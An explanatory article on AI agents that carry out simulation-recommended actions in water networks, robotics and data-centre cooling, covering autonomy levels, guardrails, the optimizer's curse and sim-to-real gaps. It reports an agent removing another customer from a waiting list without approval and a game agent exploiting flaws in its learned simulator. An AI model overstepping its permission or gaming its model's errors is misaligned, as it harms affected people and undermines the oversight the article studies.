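# AI agents that carry out decisions recommended by a simulation, and the guardrails they need

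## From recommending an action to carrying it out

Operators of factories, power grids, water networks and computer systems often use a simulated model, meaning any model that predicts what an action would do without anyone taking it. Software tries candidate actions on the model and picks the one with the best predicted result. In older systems, a person reads that result and decides what to do. Some newer systems send the command directly to the pump, breaker or server. Such a system is an agent, meaning an AI system that chooses actions towards a goal and can carry them out through tools or controls. Its commands go to production, the real system in use.

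The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) draws the same boundary. Generative AI makes content for people to use or act on, while agentic AI plans and acts without needing a person to step in. An owner who lets software do this grants it a right to act, which the owner can later narrow or take back using guardrails. Guardrails are limits or checks, outside the part that chooses an action, that can block, change or undo that action.

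### The loop

Suppose a water utility must decide at ten in the evening how to run its pumps for the next 24 hours. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022) lists the competing goals in such a decision. The utility has to supply the water, limit its electricity use, respect safety limits, avoid switching pumps so often that they wear out, and keep the water in its tanks moving so that it stays fresh. Its software has ten schedules to choose from (the figures that follow are invented).

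The software first measures the tank level, which is 62 per cent, and then simulates all ten schedules. Three let the tank fall below the 30 per cent that the utility keeps for firefighting, and two switch the pumps too often. Of the five that remain, the cheapest costs €410 in electricity, fills the tank overnight and lets it drop to 34 per cent during the evening peak. The software chooses that schedule, and a separate check compares it with fixed rules. If it passes, the commands go out to the pumps. At six in the morning the system compares the predicted tank level, 90 per cent, with the gauge reading, 83 per cent.

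The seven-point gap could be due to high overnight demand, a leak or a bad model. Comparing the prediction with the result is the only step that tests the model against the world, and it is especially important because picking the best of ten predictions tends to favour one that is too optimistic. If the gap is large enough, the utility can stop the schedule and hand over to a fallback, the simpler controller or safe state that takes over when the agent is stopped or fails. For a tank, this may be just a float switch that starts a pump when the water gets low.

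### Simulation before deployment and simulation at each decision

"We tested it in simulation" can describe two different practices. Engineers may use a simulator to train or test an agent before they deploy it. They may also have the system simulate its candidate actions when it makes a decision, before it carries one out. This second practice is called lookahead, and the ten schedules above are an example of it.

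Pump control has examples of both. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* (2020) notes that earlier scheduling methods relied on simulating the network, which limits their use once the network grows too large or complex. Using Barcelona's water network as an example, it presents an agent that learns in advance and then sets pump speeds in real time. Such an agent is fast because it goes directly from measurements to a setting, but any fault in the training simulator becomes part of its behaviour, and there may be no forecast of an action's effects to compare with later gauge readings.

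Lookahead supplies a forecast for every action, but it takes computing time and needs a model that matches the present state of the plant. A digital twin is a simulated model of one particular real system, kept up to date with that system's measurements. Johnson (2026), writing for the Digital Twin Consortium, an industry association, distinguishes a twin from a static model by this synchronisation: "An AI agent reasoning about a snapshot is not reasoning about an operation." If the twin still holds yesterday's tank level, all ten forecasts start from the wrong value.

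A buyer should therefore ask whether a vendor's agent simulates each action before taking it or was only tested in simulation before deployment. An agent that passed every trial in a digital twin may still act without running a simulation first.

### What the model is made of

A physics-based model of the water network solves equations based on the rules that water flowing into a pipe junction must flow out and that friction reduces pressure along the way. It can give a sensible answer for a schedule that nobody has run. Its errors come mostly from its inputs, such as a valve that the drawings show as open but a repair crew left shut, or pipes that are rougher than their records indicate.

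Other models learn from logs. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) describes a machine-learning simulation built from a utility's operating records from 2019 to 2023, at 15-minute intervals. The simulation covers a network with six pump and valve stations, six reservoirs and 18 demand zones, and forecasts a day's demand and the resulting tank levels. A learned model that predicts the next state of an environment from its history and a proposed action is called a world model. Its weakness is that the logs contain only what operators actually did. If they never left every pump off for six hours in August, the prediction for doing so is a guess, and the output may not mark it as one. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, by the US cyber agency CISA, the Australian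 Signals Directorate and partners from five other countries, includes a warning that accuracy can also fall as new data departs from the training data or as the plant changes its process.

A language model can also serve as a simulator by describing what a command would probably do. It doesn't need equations, so it can cover cases where none exist, such as the effect of deleting a configuration file. But its description can be plausible and false, and can change the next time the model is run. The same agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control.

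More often, the language model plans and another component makes the predictions. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a digital twin supplies the plant's current state and the functions that the agent may call, and the language model reasons over them. Xia's prototypes automated much of the manual work, but he names three limits: the approach depends on precise digital representations, language models need a lot of computing power, and safety-critical conditions still require a person.

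### The steps of authority

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of automation to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a more recent scale that sorts agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The same pump software could therefore be designed for any of these five user roles.

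Four steps cover most arrangements in which an agent acts on a simulation's recommendations. Two terms help describe these steps. An approval gate is a point where an action waits until a person permits it. Operating limits are the range of actions and resulting states within which an agent may act without asking.

| Step | Who can stop an action | Time they have |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The operator, by not carrying it out | As long as they like, though the advice goes stale |
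| Execution after approval | The approver, at the approval gate | As long as the gate waits |
| Execution within operating limits, with a human override | Automatic checks beforehand; an operator once it is under way | For the operator, from noticing the problem until the damage is done |
| Execution with later review | Automatic checks only | None for the action under review; the reviewer can only undo it or change the next one |

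If an operator doesn't respond because they are asleep, busy or unsure, an action that needs their approval is blocked, but an action they can only override goes ahead.

How useful an override is depends on how quickly the physical system changes. A tank takes hours to drain, so an operator who checks it twice a night can still intervene in time. A valve that slams shut can send a pressure surge down the main within seconds, so an override is of little practical use. Stopping the agent may not be enough either, so the *Agentic AI addendum introduction* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency calls for rollback and a return to the last known safe state, in addition to a kill switch.

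An approval gate can also provide little protection. Feng and colleagues list "rubber stamping" as an open problem, and point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous is nearly as risky as one that needs none.

### Taking the person out

Suppose the tank gauge sticks at 90 per cent. All ten forecasts then start from a nearly full tank, and the cheapest schedule leaves the pumps off through the expensive daytime hours. The rule check passes the schedule because it uses the same gauge reading. If the software only gives advice, an operator has to carry out the schedule, and may or may not notice that the level has not moved since dawn. If the software carries out the schedule itself, no one has to check it first, and the fault may go unnoticed until a customer has no water.

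A second sensor would catch the faulty reading without a person. The comparison step would too, because by noon the model predicts a falling level and the gauge still reads 90. Either guardrail works only if someone has set it up to stop the pumps.

Agents can make this kind of mistake even in routine tasks. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an incident, reported in August 2026, in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user had asked. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. If the agent had proposed the removal instead of carrying it out, the user could have refused.

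The case for removing the person from this step is nonetheless strong. If each of six pump stations gets a fresh setting every 15 minutes, the utility makes 576 decisions a day. An operator who spends two minutes on each needs more than 19 hours. So the operator skips some, enters others late and rounds off a few, and the plant is no longer in the state for which the software computed the next setting. Google moved its data-centre cooling from advice to direct control partly to spare operators the work of carrying out recommendations by hand.

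The person reviewing the recommendations is also often tired or distracted. Control rooms now face more than 1,000 alarms a day, up from a historical norm of 60 to 100, according to *The Industrial AI Agent Manifesto* (van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, 2026). Feng and colleagues write that when the information is too complex for the user to follow, involving the user may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. Delay also does harm, for example when a burst water main floods a street while someone reads the recommendation to shut it off.

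But an agent that acts quickly also carries out bad decisions quickly. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them, and they advise owners to limit such control when no human is in the loop. Operators also know things that no sensor reports, such as that a contractor is working inside a drained pipe that morning. The agencies also expect people who rely on the system to lose the skill of running the plant by hand, which is a problem if manual control is the fallback.

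The case for letting the agent act directly is hard to rebut for a tank with half a day's water in it, provided that the agent cannot touch the float switch. The case is much weaker for actions that nobody can undo. The joint guidance on agentic AI, which Cybersecurity Dive quotes, similarly calls for human approval wherever "the cost of error is high", such as when resetting systems or deleting critical records.

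### What industry proposes

Vendors mostly promise agents that can act while people keep oversight. Microsoft's *Agentic AI for plant operations* describes systems that recommend actions and "in some cases initiate workflow steps", and advises plants to decide early which actions an agent may recommend and which it may execute. Its main example is Yara's fertiliser plant at Porsgrunn, where Microsoft says recovery from shutdowns became up to 70 per cent faster and field trips fell by 60 per cent. Microsoft credits these gains to a digital twin that gave people access to scattered data, so the gains are not evidence about agents that act. Siemens' *How Agentic AI Can Transform Industrial Operations* describes future agents that spot a fault on a production line, find its cause and adjust the process upstream, while experts keep final approval. Matthias Loskyll, who leads AI and robotics at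 Siemens Digital Industries, is more open about the trade-off: "We give away certain control in this very critical environment."

The most detailed rules are in van Schalkwyk and Whiteley's manifesto, which the Digital Twin Consortium published in February 2026 with a note that the opinions are the authors' own. It sets out ten "laws", and the most relevant one here separates choosing an action from executing it. An agent may plan and request actions, but it cannot directly control a pump or valve. A validation layer with fixed rules decides which requests are carried out. In a companion piece, *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, they give the reason: "Direct execution authority is a single point of failure."

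The agent's authority then depends on the zone. In the green zone it acts alone, in the yellow zone it acts and notifies a person, and in the red zone it must escalate to a person. The agent starts with read-only access, then may give advice, then may act in green zones, and finally may act in yellow zones too. The operations, safety and plant managers must all sign off on each increase in autonomy. When conditions worsen, control steps down from the full agent to closer human oversight, then to rule-based automation, then to manual operation with the agent advising, and finally to manual operation alone. Changes that the agent learns never go live automatically. They first run in "shadow mode", alongside the real system without affecting it.

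Much of this is sound engineering, but van Schalkwyk and Whiteley overstate its reliability when they write that safety is "structurally guaranteed, not probabilistically predicted". A fixed rule that relies on a stuck gauge gives the same wrong answer every time. Real-time simulation appears only among their advanced criteria, so an agent can meet the baseline without any lookahead. Operators also need clear instructions for the yellow zone, where the rules on emergency stops let the agent act and tell a person, but the deployment plan calls for a "human-in-loop".

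Van Schalkwyk also has a clear commercial interest, because his company, XMPro, sells industrial agent software. The manifesto requires at least 15 days of continuous autonomous operation before a site accepts an agent, and XMPro (2026) advertises "15+ days" on the page that announces the manifesto. At a water utility, a 15-day trial would test the agent in only one stretch of weather. For the final stage, the manifesto measures success by a human intervention rate below 5 per cent, which a site would also achieve if its operators had stopped monitoring the agent.

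## Why the best action in a simulation can fail in the real system

Software that acts on a simulation's best result can choose badly even when the simulation is right on average, because picking the best result introduces a bias. Some of the ten predictions for the pump schedules are too high and some are too low. The schedule with the highest prediction is probably a good one, but the simulation has probably also overestimated it.

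Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proved that choosing the schedule with the highest prediction is enough to cause it. Suppose the model is unbiased, so that its error on any given schedule averages zero. The chosen schedule's prediction is at least as high as the prediction for the truly best schedule, and its true value is no higher than the best schedule's. The model must therefore overstate the chosen schedule by at least as much as it overstates the best one, and its error on the best one averages zero.

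### Ten schedules on a hot day

Suppose the utility judges its schedules for a hot day by one number, the lowest level that the tank reaches, and wants to keep its 30 per cent firefighting reserve. Across the schedules that the software considers, the true lowest level averages 24 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The model's errors average zero and also have a standard deviation of 4 points. True levels and errors are independent, and both follow the bell-shaped normal curve. (These figures are invented too.)

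The arithmetic is easier if tank levels are measured in units of 4 percentage points above or below 24 per cent. True values and errors then each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the firefighting reserve is 1.5. A prediction is a true value plus an error, so predictions have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal curve averages 1.54, according to Smith and Winkler's figures. The highest prediction therefore averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18, which is a tank level of 32.7 per cent.

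Because true values and errors have the same spread, each contributes half of a high prediction on average. The winner's true value therefore averages 1.09, or 28.4 per cent, which is below the reserve. A prediction of exactly 2.18 is almost three percentage points above the reserve, but the true value of a schedule with that prediction has a mean of 1.09 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The tank therefore dips below the reserve of 1.5 about 72 per cent of the time.

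Picking the top schedule is still the right choice, but it is a mistake to expect it to achieve its simulated score in the real system. A schedule picked at random would average 0, and one picked with a perfect model would average only 1.54.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ greatly in true value. With three options whose true values are spaced one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. With a spacing of three standard deviations, the average shortfall is 0.07. Smith and Winkler originally printed 0.22 instead of 0.54, a mistake they traced in their 2007 correction to the simulation they had used.

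Errors shared by all the forecasts also weaken this effect. If a stuck gauge raises all ten forecasts by the same amount, it doesn't favor any schedule. But all ten forecasts are then too high, which is a separate problem that the proof doesn't cover because it assumes an unbiased model.

### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a prediction as noisy evidence and combine it with what one would have expected before running the model. With normal curves, this means pulling each prediction back towards the average:

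corrected value = average + (variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)) × (prediction − average)

The corrected forecast for the winning schedule is 24 + (16 ÷ 32) × 8.7, or about 28.4 per cent. The rule check blocks the schedule at this value but would have passed it at the raw forecast of 32.7 per cent.

If the model is equally uncertain about every schedule, shrinking leaves their order unchanged. But suppose one schedule turns every pump off for six hours, and the model predicts a lowest level of 36 per cent. The logs contain nothing similar, so the standard deviation of the error is 8 points. The fraction falls to 16 ÷ 80 and the corrected value is 26.4 per cent, so the ordinary schedule ranks higher. Penalising uncertain actions is a rougher way to get the same effect.

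A corrected value is still only an average. To be 95 per cent sure of keeping the reserve, this utility would need a raw prediction of about 45 per cent. Its model would almost never produce that, so the utility needs a better model or a bigger tank.

The correction also assumes that the decision-maker knows how true values and errors vary, which *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) raises as the main problem with the method. One way to address this is to estimate the variation from past decisions. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) does this for online experiments at Meta, with a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment, and reports less bias than with existing methods. A utility that has saved its forecasts and gauge readings could do something similar, though it would have far less data, and none for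 schedules it has never run.

The model's own uncertainty estimate may not fill that gap. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined a neural network that predicts a four-legged robot's movements and estimates its uncertainty from the disagreement among five predictions. The disagreement was a good guide to which forecasts would be worse, but only 4.6 per cent of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68 per cent for a well-calibrated estimate. Software that used these uncertainty estimates in the formula would shrink its predictions far too little.

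### Flaws that a search can find

When the simulation's errors are random, a wider search still finds a better schedule on average, though it also widens the gap between the predicted and true levels. If the software tried 1,000 schedules instead of ten, the best-scoring schedule's predicted level would average about 42 per cent and its true level about 33 per cent.

That result depends on errors following the normal curve everywhere. A learned model can have regions where it badly overestimates the score, and a search for the highest score will tend to end up there. Ha and Schmidhuber give the classic example in *World Models* (2018). They recorded 10,000 plays, made with random moves, of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, and used them to train a world model to predict what happens next and whether the player dies. They then trained an agent entirely inside that model, scoring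 it by how many time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

In some early runs, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent's movements could make it vanish. With the world model's randomness set very low, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the simulation but only 193 in the real game, compared with 210 for an agent that moved at random.

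Ha and Schmidhuber then made the world model more random, so that a trick that worked once might fail the next time. At the best setting, the simulated score fell to 918 and the real score rose to 1,092. With more randomness than that, both scores fell. Ha and Schmidhuber compared the settings by playing the real game 100 times for each. That is harmless with a game, but a water utility can't use 100 hot days to test each setting of its simulator.

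The six-hour pump shutdown could be a flaw of this kind. Because it uses no electricity, a search for the cheapest schedule will favour it whenever the model wrongly predicts that the tank will stay full. An engineer who writes ten schedules might not include it, but an optimiser that can set every pump at every quarter-hour will probably find it.

### Errors that build up over time

A full-day forecast is a series of short forecasts, each starting from the result of the one before. With 15-minute steps, there are 96 of them. If the model overstates the tank level by 0.1 points at each step, the forecast is 9.6 points too high by the end of the day. If the errors are the same size but random and independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error at the end of the day is about one point. In an unstable system such as a walking robot, a small early error can also grow without any new errors,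 because the simulated robot starts to tip over when the real one would not.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, derived a limit on the damage. They consider a policy, the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into an action. Its real score is at least its simulated score minus a penalty, and the main term of that penalty is

2γr(m + 2d) ÷ (1 − γ)²

where m is the model's error on a single step, d is how far the policy has moved from the one that produced the training data, and r is the largest reward for one step. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.99 the agent in effect plans about 100 steps ahead, and the division by (1 − γ)² multiplies the errors by 10,000.

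The bound describes a worst case, and Janner and colleagues call it too pessimistic to guide practice. Taken literally, a version for shorter simulations implies that the model should not be used at all. They therefore tested simulations of different lengths on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Simulations of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective training. At 200 steps the model was still accurate enough, but the agent learned less well than with shorter simulations. Single-step simulations, each starting from a recorded real state, kept much of the benefit of using the model.

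With short simulations, the predicted scores closely matched the scores in the test environment and tended to be too low across the tasks. So an agent does not always exploit errors in its model. However, the "real" environment in these tests was itself a physics simulator, so the tests leave out worn parts and faulty sensors.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that most later methods also keep their simulations to between 1 and 20 steps. Its own method instead runs each simulation until the estimated uncertainty crosses a threshold. A utility that has to get through the evening peak needs to plan more than 15 minutes ahead. It can plan the full day, carry out the first 15 minutes, read the gauges and plan again. Each plan then starts from a measurement, although its first action still depends on a forecast of the whole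 day.

Buyers should ask how far ahead a vendor tested its model. After Singh removed 30 per cent of the connections in his robot simulator, it kept 90 per cent of its predictive skill one step ahead but only 39 per cent over 100 steps, or two seconds of walking. A more accurate model can also produce a worse controller. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the original simulator, and all 18 predicted better than the original at one step and at eight, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed. He tested the policies in a physics model he built, with one robot on flat ground, so the numbers may not apply to other systems.

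### The measured gap

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well the same policy does in each. A simulator can be wrong about many things that don't affect the task, so the performance gap is the one to measure before letting an agent act.

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five controllers for a low-cost robot arm in a digital twin and on the physical arm, using the same 45 arrangements of household objects. Every controller did better in the twin, by between 9 and 31 percentage points. The best controller's success rate fell from 84 per cent in the twin to 64 per cent on the real arm, and another's fell from 49 to 18. In 57 cases a controller succeeded in the twin and failed on the real arm, and the reverse happened in only 10. Much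 of the trouble on the real arm came from a plastic bin that was far lighter than its simulated copy, so the arm knocked it out of place.

The five controllers ranked in the same order in both settings. Hickok concludes that the twin is good for comparing controllers but that its success rates are an upper bound. That seems fair for his arm, though with 45 trials, a measured rate of 64 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 50 to 77 per cent.

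Other robot studies suggest that neither half of his conclusion holds generally. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), the model that ranked first in a widely available simulator came fourth of five on a real robot. Repairing the physics engine made the two rankings nearly match, but the top four models had between 20 and 24 successes in 30 real trials, so their order could be due to chance. *DREAM* (2026) found a simulator that mostly underestimated real success rates, by 7 to 14 points. An owner therefore can't estimate real performance by subtracting a standard allowance from a vendor's simulated success rate.

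*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro et al., 2026) describes a heating controller that is a closer match to industrial control. The researchers trained it in a digital twin of a real house, then installed it in the house without further training. It kept the rooms within the comfort limits for part of a heating season. Five of the seven authors work for Georg Fischer, and the controller is a commercial product. Underfloor heating also changes slowly, which leaves time to notice a mistake.

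### Stale state and feedback

A forecast that was correct when the software made it can be wrong by the time the action starts. Suppose the software reads the tank's water level at ten o'clock and spends eight minutes on its simulations. At 10:04, the fire brigade opens two hydrants. The software then chooses the best schedule for the ten o'clock level, which is no longer the actual level. This problem, called stale state, gets worse when a plan waits for approval. The main guardrail is to read the gauges again just before acting and reject the plan if it is outdated.

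Tests often hide the harm that slow decisions can cause. In Hickok's experiments, the simulator paused while the language model computed its next move, and the physical arm held still too. The agent built on that model took a median of 197 seconds per attempt, compared with 38 seconds for the learned controller it used for grasping. The delay does no harm on a table where nothing else moves, but an object on a conveyor belt would be gone by the time the arm moved.

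Actions also take time. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that doesn't know how long real breakers on a power grid take to switch. If it operates several in quick succession, it can cause a short circuit. Several agents can also make each other's forecasts outdated. If six pump stations each have their own agent and all six agents find that electricity is cheapest at midnight, they may start their pumps together and overload a supply that each had simulated as available.

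Feedback is a slower problem. An agent's actions change the data its model learns from, which changes the model and then the agent's next actions. Janner and colleagues measured one part of this loop by training a model on data from one policy, then improving the policy without retraining the model. The model's error grew as the policy moved away from the original, but it grew more slowly when the model had started with more data.

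Retraining helps the model more for some actions than for others. If the agent has filled the tank every night for a year, the recent logs contain almost no daytime filling, so retraining on them does little to improve predictions about it. The model's average error may still be very low, because nearly every test case also involves filling at night.

Ha and Schmidhuber propose repeatedly letting the agent act, recording what happens and retraining the model. This corrects overly optimistic predictions, because the agent tries the action and records a worse result than the model predicted. In production, each of these corrections requires a real failure. Overly pessimistic predictions can go uncorrected for years, because the agent avoids the action and so records no results for it.

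### How much a trial proves

Suppose a controller fails on a fraction p of its decisions, independently each time. The chance that it makes n decisions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n decisions without a failure, 3/n is therefore the approximate 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, as any higher rate would have given that result less than a 5 per cent chance. Thirty decisions without a failure support a failure rate below about 10 per cent, and 3,000 are needed to support a rate below 0.1 per cent.

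Even an error rate of 0.1 per cent is high for a controller that acts often. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. At that error rate, its chance of making at least one error in a day is 1 − 0.999^288, or about 25 per cent, and it will make eight or nine errors a month on average.

The same rule works with time in place of decisions. To show that a controller makes less than one error a year, the utility needs about three years without an error. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley's manifesto requires 15 days of autonomous operation. If those days passed without an error, they would show only that the controller averages less than one error every five days.

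All of this assumes that decisions fail independently, but decisions five minutes apart rarely do, because they share a gauge, a model and the weather. Suppose the only errors come from a gauge that sticks for a whole day, one day in every thousand, and spoils all 288 decisions. The average error rate is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of an error on any given day is now 0.1 per cent instead of 25 per cent. On a day when the gauge sticks, the errors are all in the same direction and may empty the tank. The trial's sample size is also the number of days, not decisions, so 15 days without an error cannot rule out a failure rate of almost one day in five.

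Singh applies this reasoning to his own data, a recording that can be cut into 9,609 overlapping windows but contains only 20 separate stretches long enough for his longest forecasts. He therefore treats 20 as the sample size.

The trials must also come from the system in which the agent will act. One of Hickok's controllers placed a single object in the bin in all nine attempts in the digital twin. The rule would put its failure rate below about a third, but on the real arm it failed six times out of nine. A million more simulated attempts would have tightened the bound without adding any information about the weight of the real bin.

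The optimizer's curse applies again if the utility tries several controllers and keeps one that had no failures. A controller that fails 10 per cent of the time has only a 4 per cent chance of passing 30 trials without a failure, but if the utility tries 20 such controllers, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The utility therefore needs to test the chosen controller in a new set of trials, and in another new set if it retrains the agent on data from those trials.

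## How Google's cooling system went from advice to direct control

A data centre turns almost all of its electricity into heat, which its operators have to remove with pumps, chillers and cooling towers before the servers slow down or fail. The settings on this equipment can be combined in a huge number of ways. Kava (2014), in *Better data centers through machine learning*, announced that Google had begun using neural networks to find better combinations. The work started as a side project by Jim Gao, an engineer on the data-centre team. Within four years, Google went from using the software to advise its operators to letting it run the cooling.

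### Advice that operators carried out

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system built from ensembles, which are groups of neural networks that learn the same task. The networks trained on temperatures, power use, pump speeds and setpoints that thousands of sensors had already recorded. A setpoint is a target, such as a water temperature, that a simpler controller maintains.

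The system used three ensembles of models learned from logs. One predicted power usage effectiveness, which is the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers used. The other two predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended action would keep the plant within its operating limits. Operators then vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves.

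Evans and Gao report a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy in a live data centre, which equals a 15 per cent cut in overhead, the energy that does not go to the computers. If a site uses 12 units of overhead energy for every 100 units of computing energy, that saves 1.8 units. The published evidence is a graph of one typical day, on which overhead drops relative to computing energy when the recommendations are switched on and jumps back when they are switched off. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers later criticised the 40 per cent claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

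The operators learned new practices from the advice, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But they told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

### Direct control

Gamble and Gao (2018) announced the direct-control system in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, when it was already running in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, software in the cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. Among the combinations that satisfy the safety constraints, the software picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it to the data centre. The local control system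 checks the commands against its own constraints before carrying them out.

The cooling system acts within operating limits without anyone approving each action, though a human can override it. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, most of them in a single line, but the failure each one addresses is fairly clear.

| Mechanism | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation, which eliminates low-confidence actions | The software trusts a forecast for settings that its data hardly covers |
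| Two-layer verification, in the cloud and then on site | The cloud software chooses an unsafe action or sends a faulty command |
| Constant communication between the cloud and the plant | The connection drops and the plant keeps following old commands |
| Continuous monitoring of the safety constraints | An action passes every check but turns out badly |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | The plant breaks a constraint and no operator reacts in time |
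| Smooth transfer during a failover | The switch itself jolts the equipment |
| Rules and heuristics as a backup | The AI is off and nothing else is ready to run the plant |
| Human override, which supersedes any AI action | An operator sees a problem that the automatic checks miss |

The on-site check is especially valuable because it doesn't depend on the cloud software being right and the operators set the boundaries. But none of the eight mechanisms is designed to handle a false sensor reading like the one from the water utility's stuck tank gauge. Gamble and Gao don't report how often any of the mechanisms was triggered.

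The improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent over nine months. Google measured efficiency in kilowatts per ton of cooling and compared it with the plants' performance before AI control. Gamble and Gao credit the growth in training data, from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. That is plausible, but a comparison with past performance can't separate the effect of better software from changes in weather, workload or equipment. The nine months included a winter, and Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, singled out the way the system learned to use winter conditions to make colder water.

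Thirty per cent is also less than the 40 per cent claimed for the recommender, but the two figures come from different measurements, so they don't show how much saving was lost by moving to direct control. Google did give up some savings by deliberately restricting the software to a narrower operating range than it could have used, putting safety and reliability first. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured. This was sensible, because a data centre failure would cost far more than a few points of cooling efficiency. Settings far from normal practice may save the most energy, but a model trained on logs has the least data about them, and operators were no longer vetting each one.

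Operators can't always tell a clever action from a mistake. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) relays an account of a tornado watch in the American Midwest, during which the AI changed a plant's settings in a way the operators found counterintuitive. After a closer look, they concluded that the change was right for saving energy in those conditions. They might have refused it under the earlier system, which only recommended changes. But with the AI in direct control, a wrong change would have been in effect while they checked it.

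### The controller for commercial buildings

Google published little about the algorithm in 2018. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a much fuller account of a later controller, BCOOLER, which DeepMind and Google built with Trane, a supplier of building-management systems. The paper describes BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the results of its actions which ones earn the highest score, and here lower energy use earns a higher score.

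BCOOLER controls a chiller plant, which makes cold water for a building's air conditioning. The chillers cool the water with a refrigeration cycle, and cooling towers release the heat outside. Fixed rules normally determine which machines run and at what setpoints. BCOOLER can take over most of those decisions, choosing 12 values at a time, including chiller temperatures, water flow and the number of pumps.

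The team used a predictor learned from each plant's own records, because it had no high-fidelity simulator of either plant. It had chosen reinforcement learning partly to avoid creating and maintaining a detailed physics model for every building. The predictor takes 50 sensor readings and a proposed action and predicts 25 numbers: average power use over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained readings will reach in that time. It is narrower than a world model because it doesn't predict the plant's full next state. Predicting the whole 15 minutes at once avoids the errors that build up over many short steps, but the model can't predict any further ahead.

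Every five minutes, BCOOLER does the following:

1. It reads the sensors and generates about 100,000 candidate actions that obey the fixed limits on settings. Most are close to the current settings, and a few are further away.
2. Ten neural networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, each make the 25 predictions for every candidate. The software calculates the mean and standard deviation of the ten answers.
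3. It drops any candidate whose predicted reading, plus a margin for uncertainty, is over the limit.
4. It scores the remaining candidates on predicted energy use, again with a margin for uncertainty, and usually picks the lowest.
5. It sends the action to the building-management system, which runs its own safety checks and can change the action before passing it on.

For a reading with an upper limit u, a candidate survives the third step only if

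μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the mean of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation and α sets how cautious the software is. The team used α = 1. The score in the fourth step is the predicted energy use plus α times its own standard deviation, so an action on which the networks disagree has to promise a bigger saving.

Here is how this works for three candidates when the water supply must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C). The limit comes from one of Luo and colleagues' examples, and the other numbers are invented.

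| Candidate | Predicted peak temperature | With margin | Predicted power | With margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 ± 0.3°F | 44.5°F | 410 ± 10 kW | 420 kW | Chosen |
| B | 44.6 ± 0.6°F | 45.2°F | 380 ± 10 kW | 390 kW | Dropped |
| C | 43.5 ± 0.4°F | 43.9°F | 400 ± 35 kW | 435 kW | Kept, but scores worse than A |

B has the lowest predicted power and a predicted temperature within the limit, but the networks disagree too much about that temperature. C's predicted power is lower than A's, but higher once the software adds the margin.

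BCOOLER explores in 5 per cent of its decisions. In these, it subtracts the uncertainty from the energy forecast instead of adding it, then chooses at random, with lower scores more likely to be picked. C now scores 365 and A scores 400, so C is the more likely choice. B is still excluded because the temperature limit also applies during exploration. BCOOLER makes a decision every five minutes, so it runs about 14 experiments a day on a working plant. Without a simulator, the team had few other ways to learn what untried settings do.

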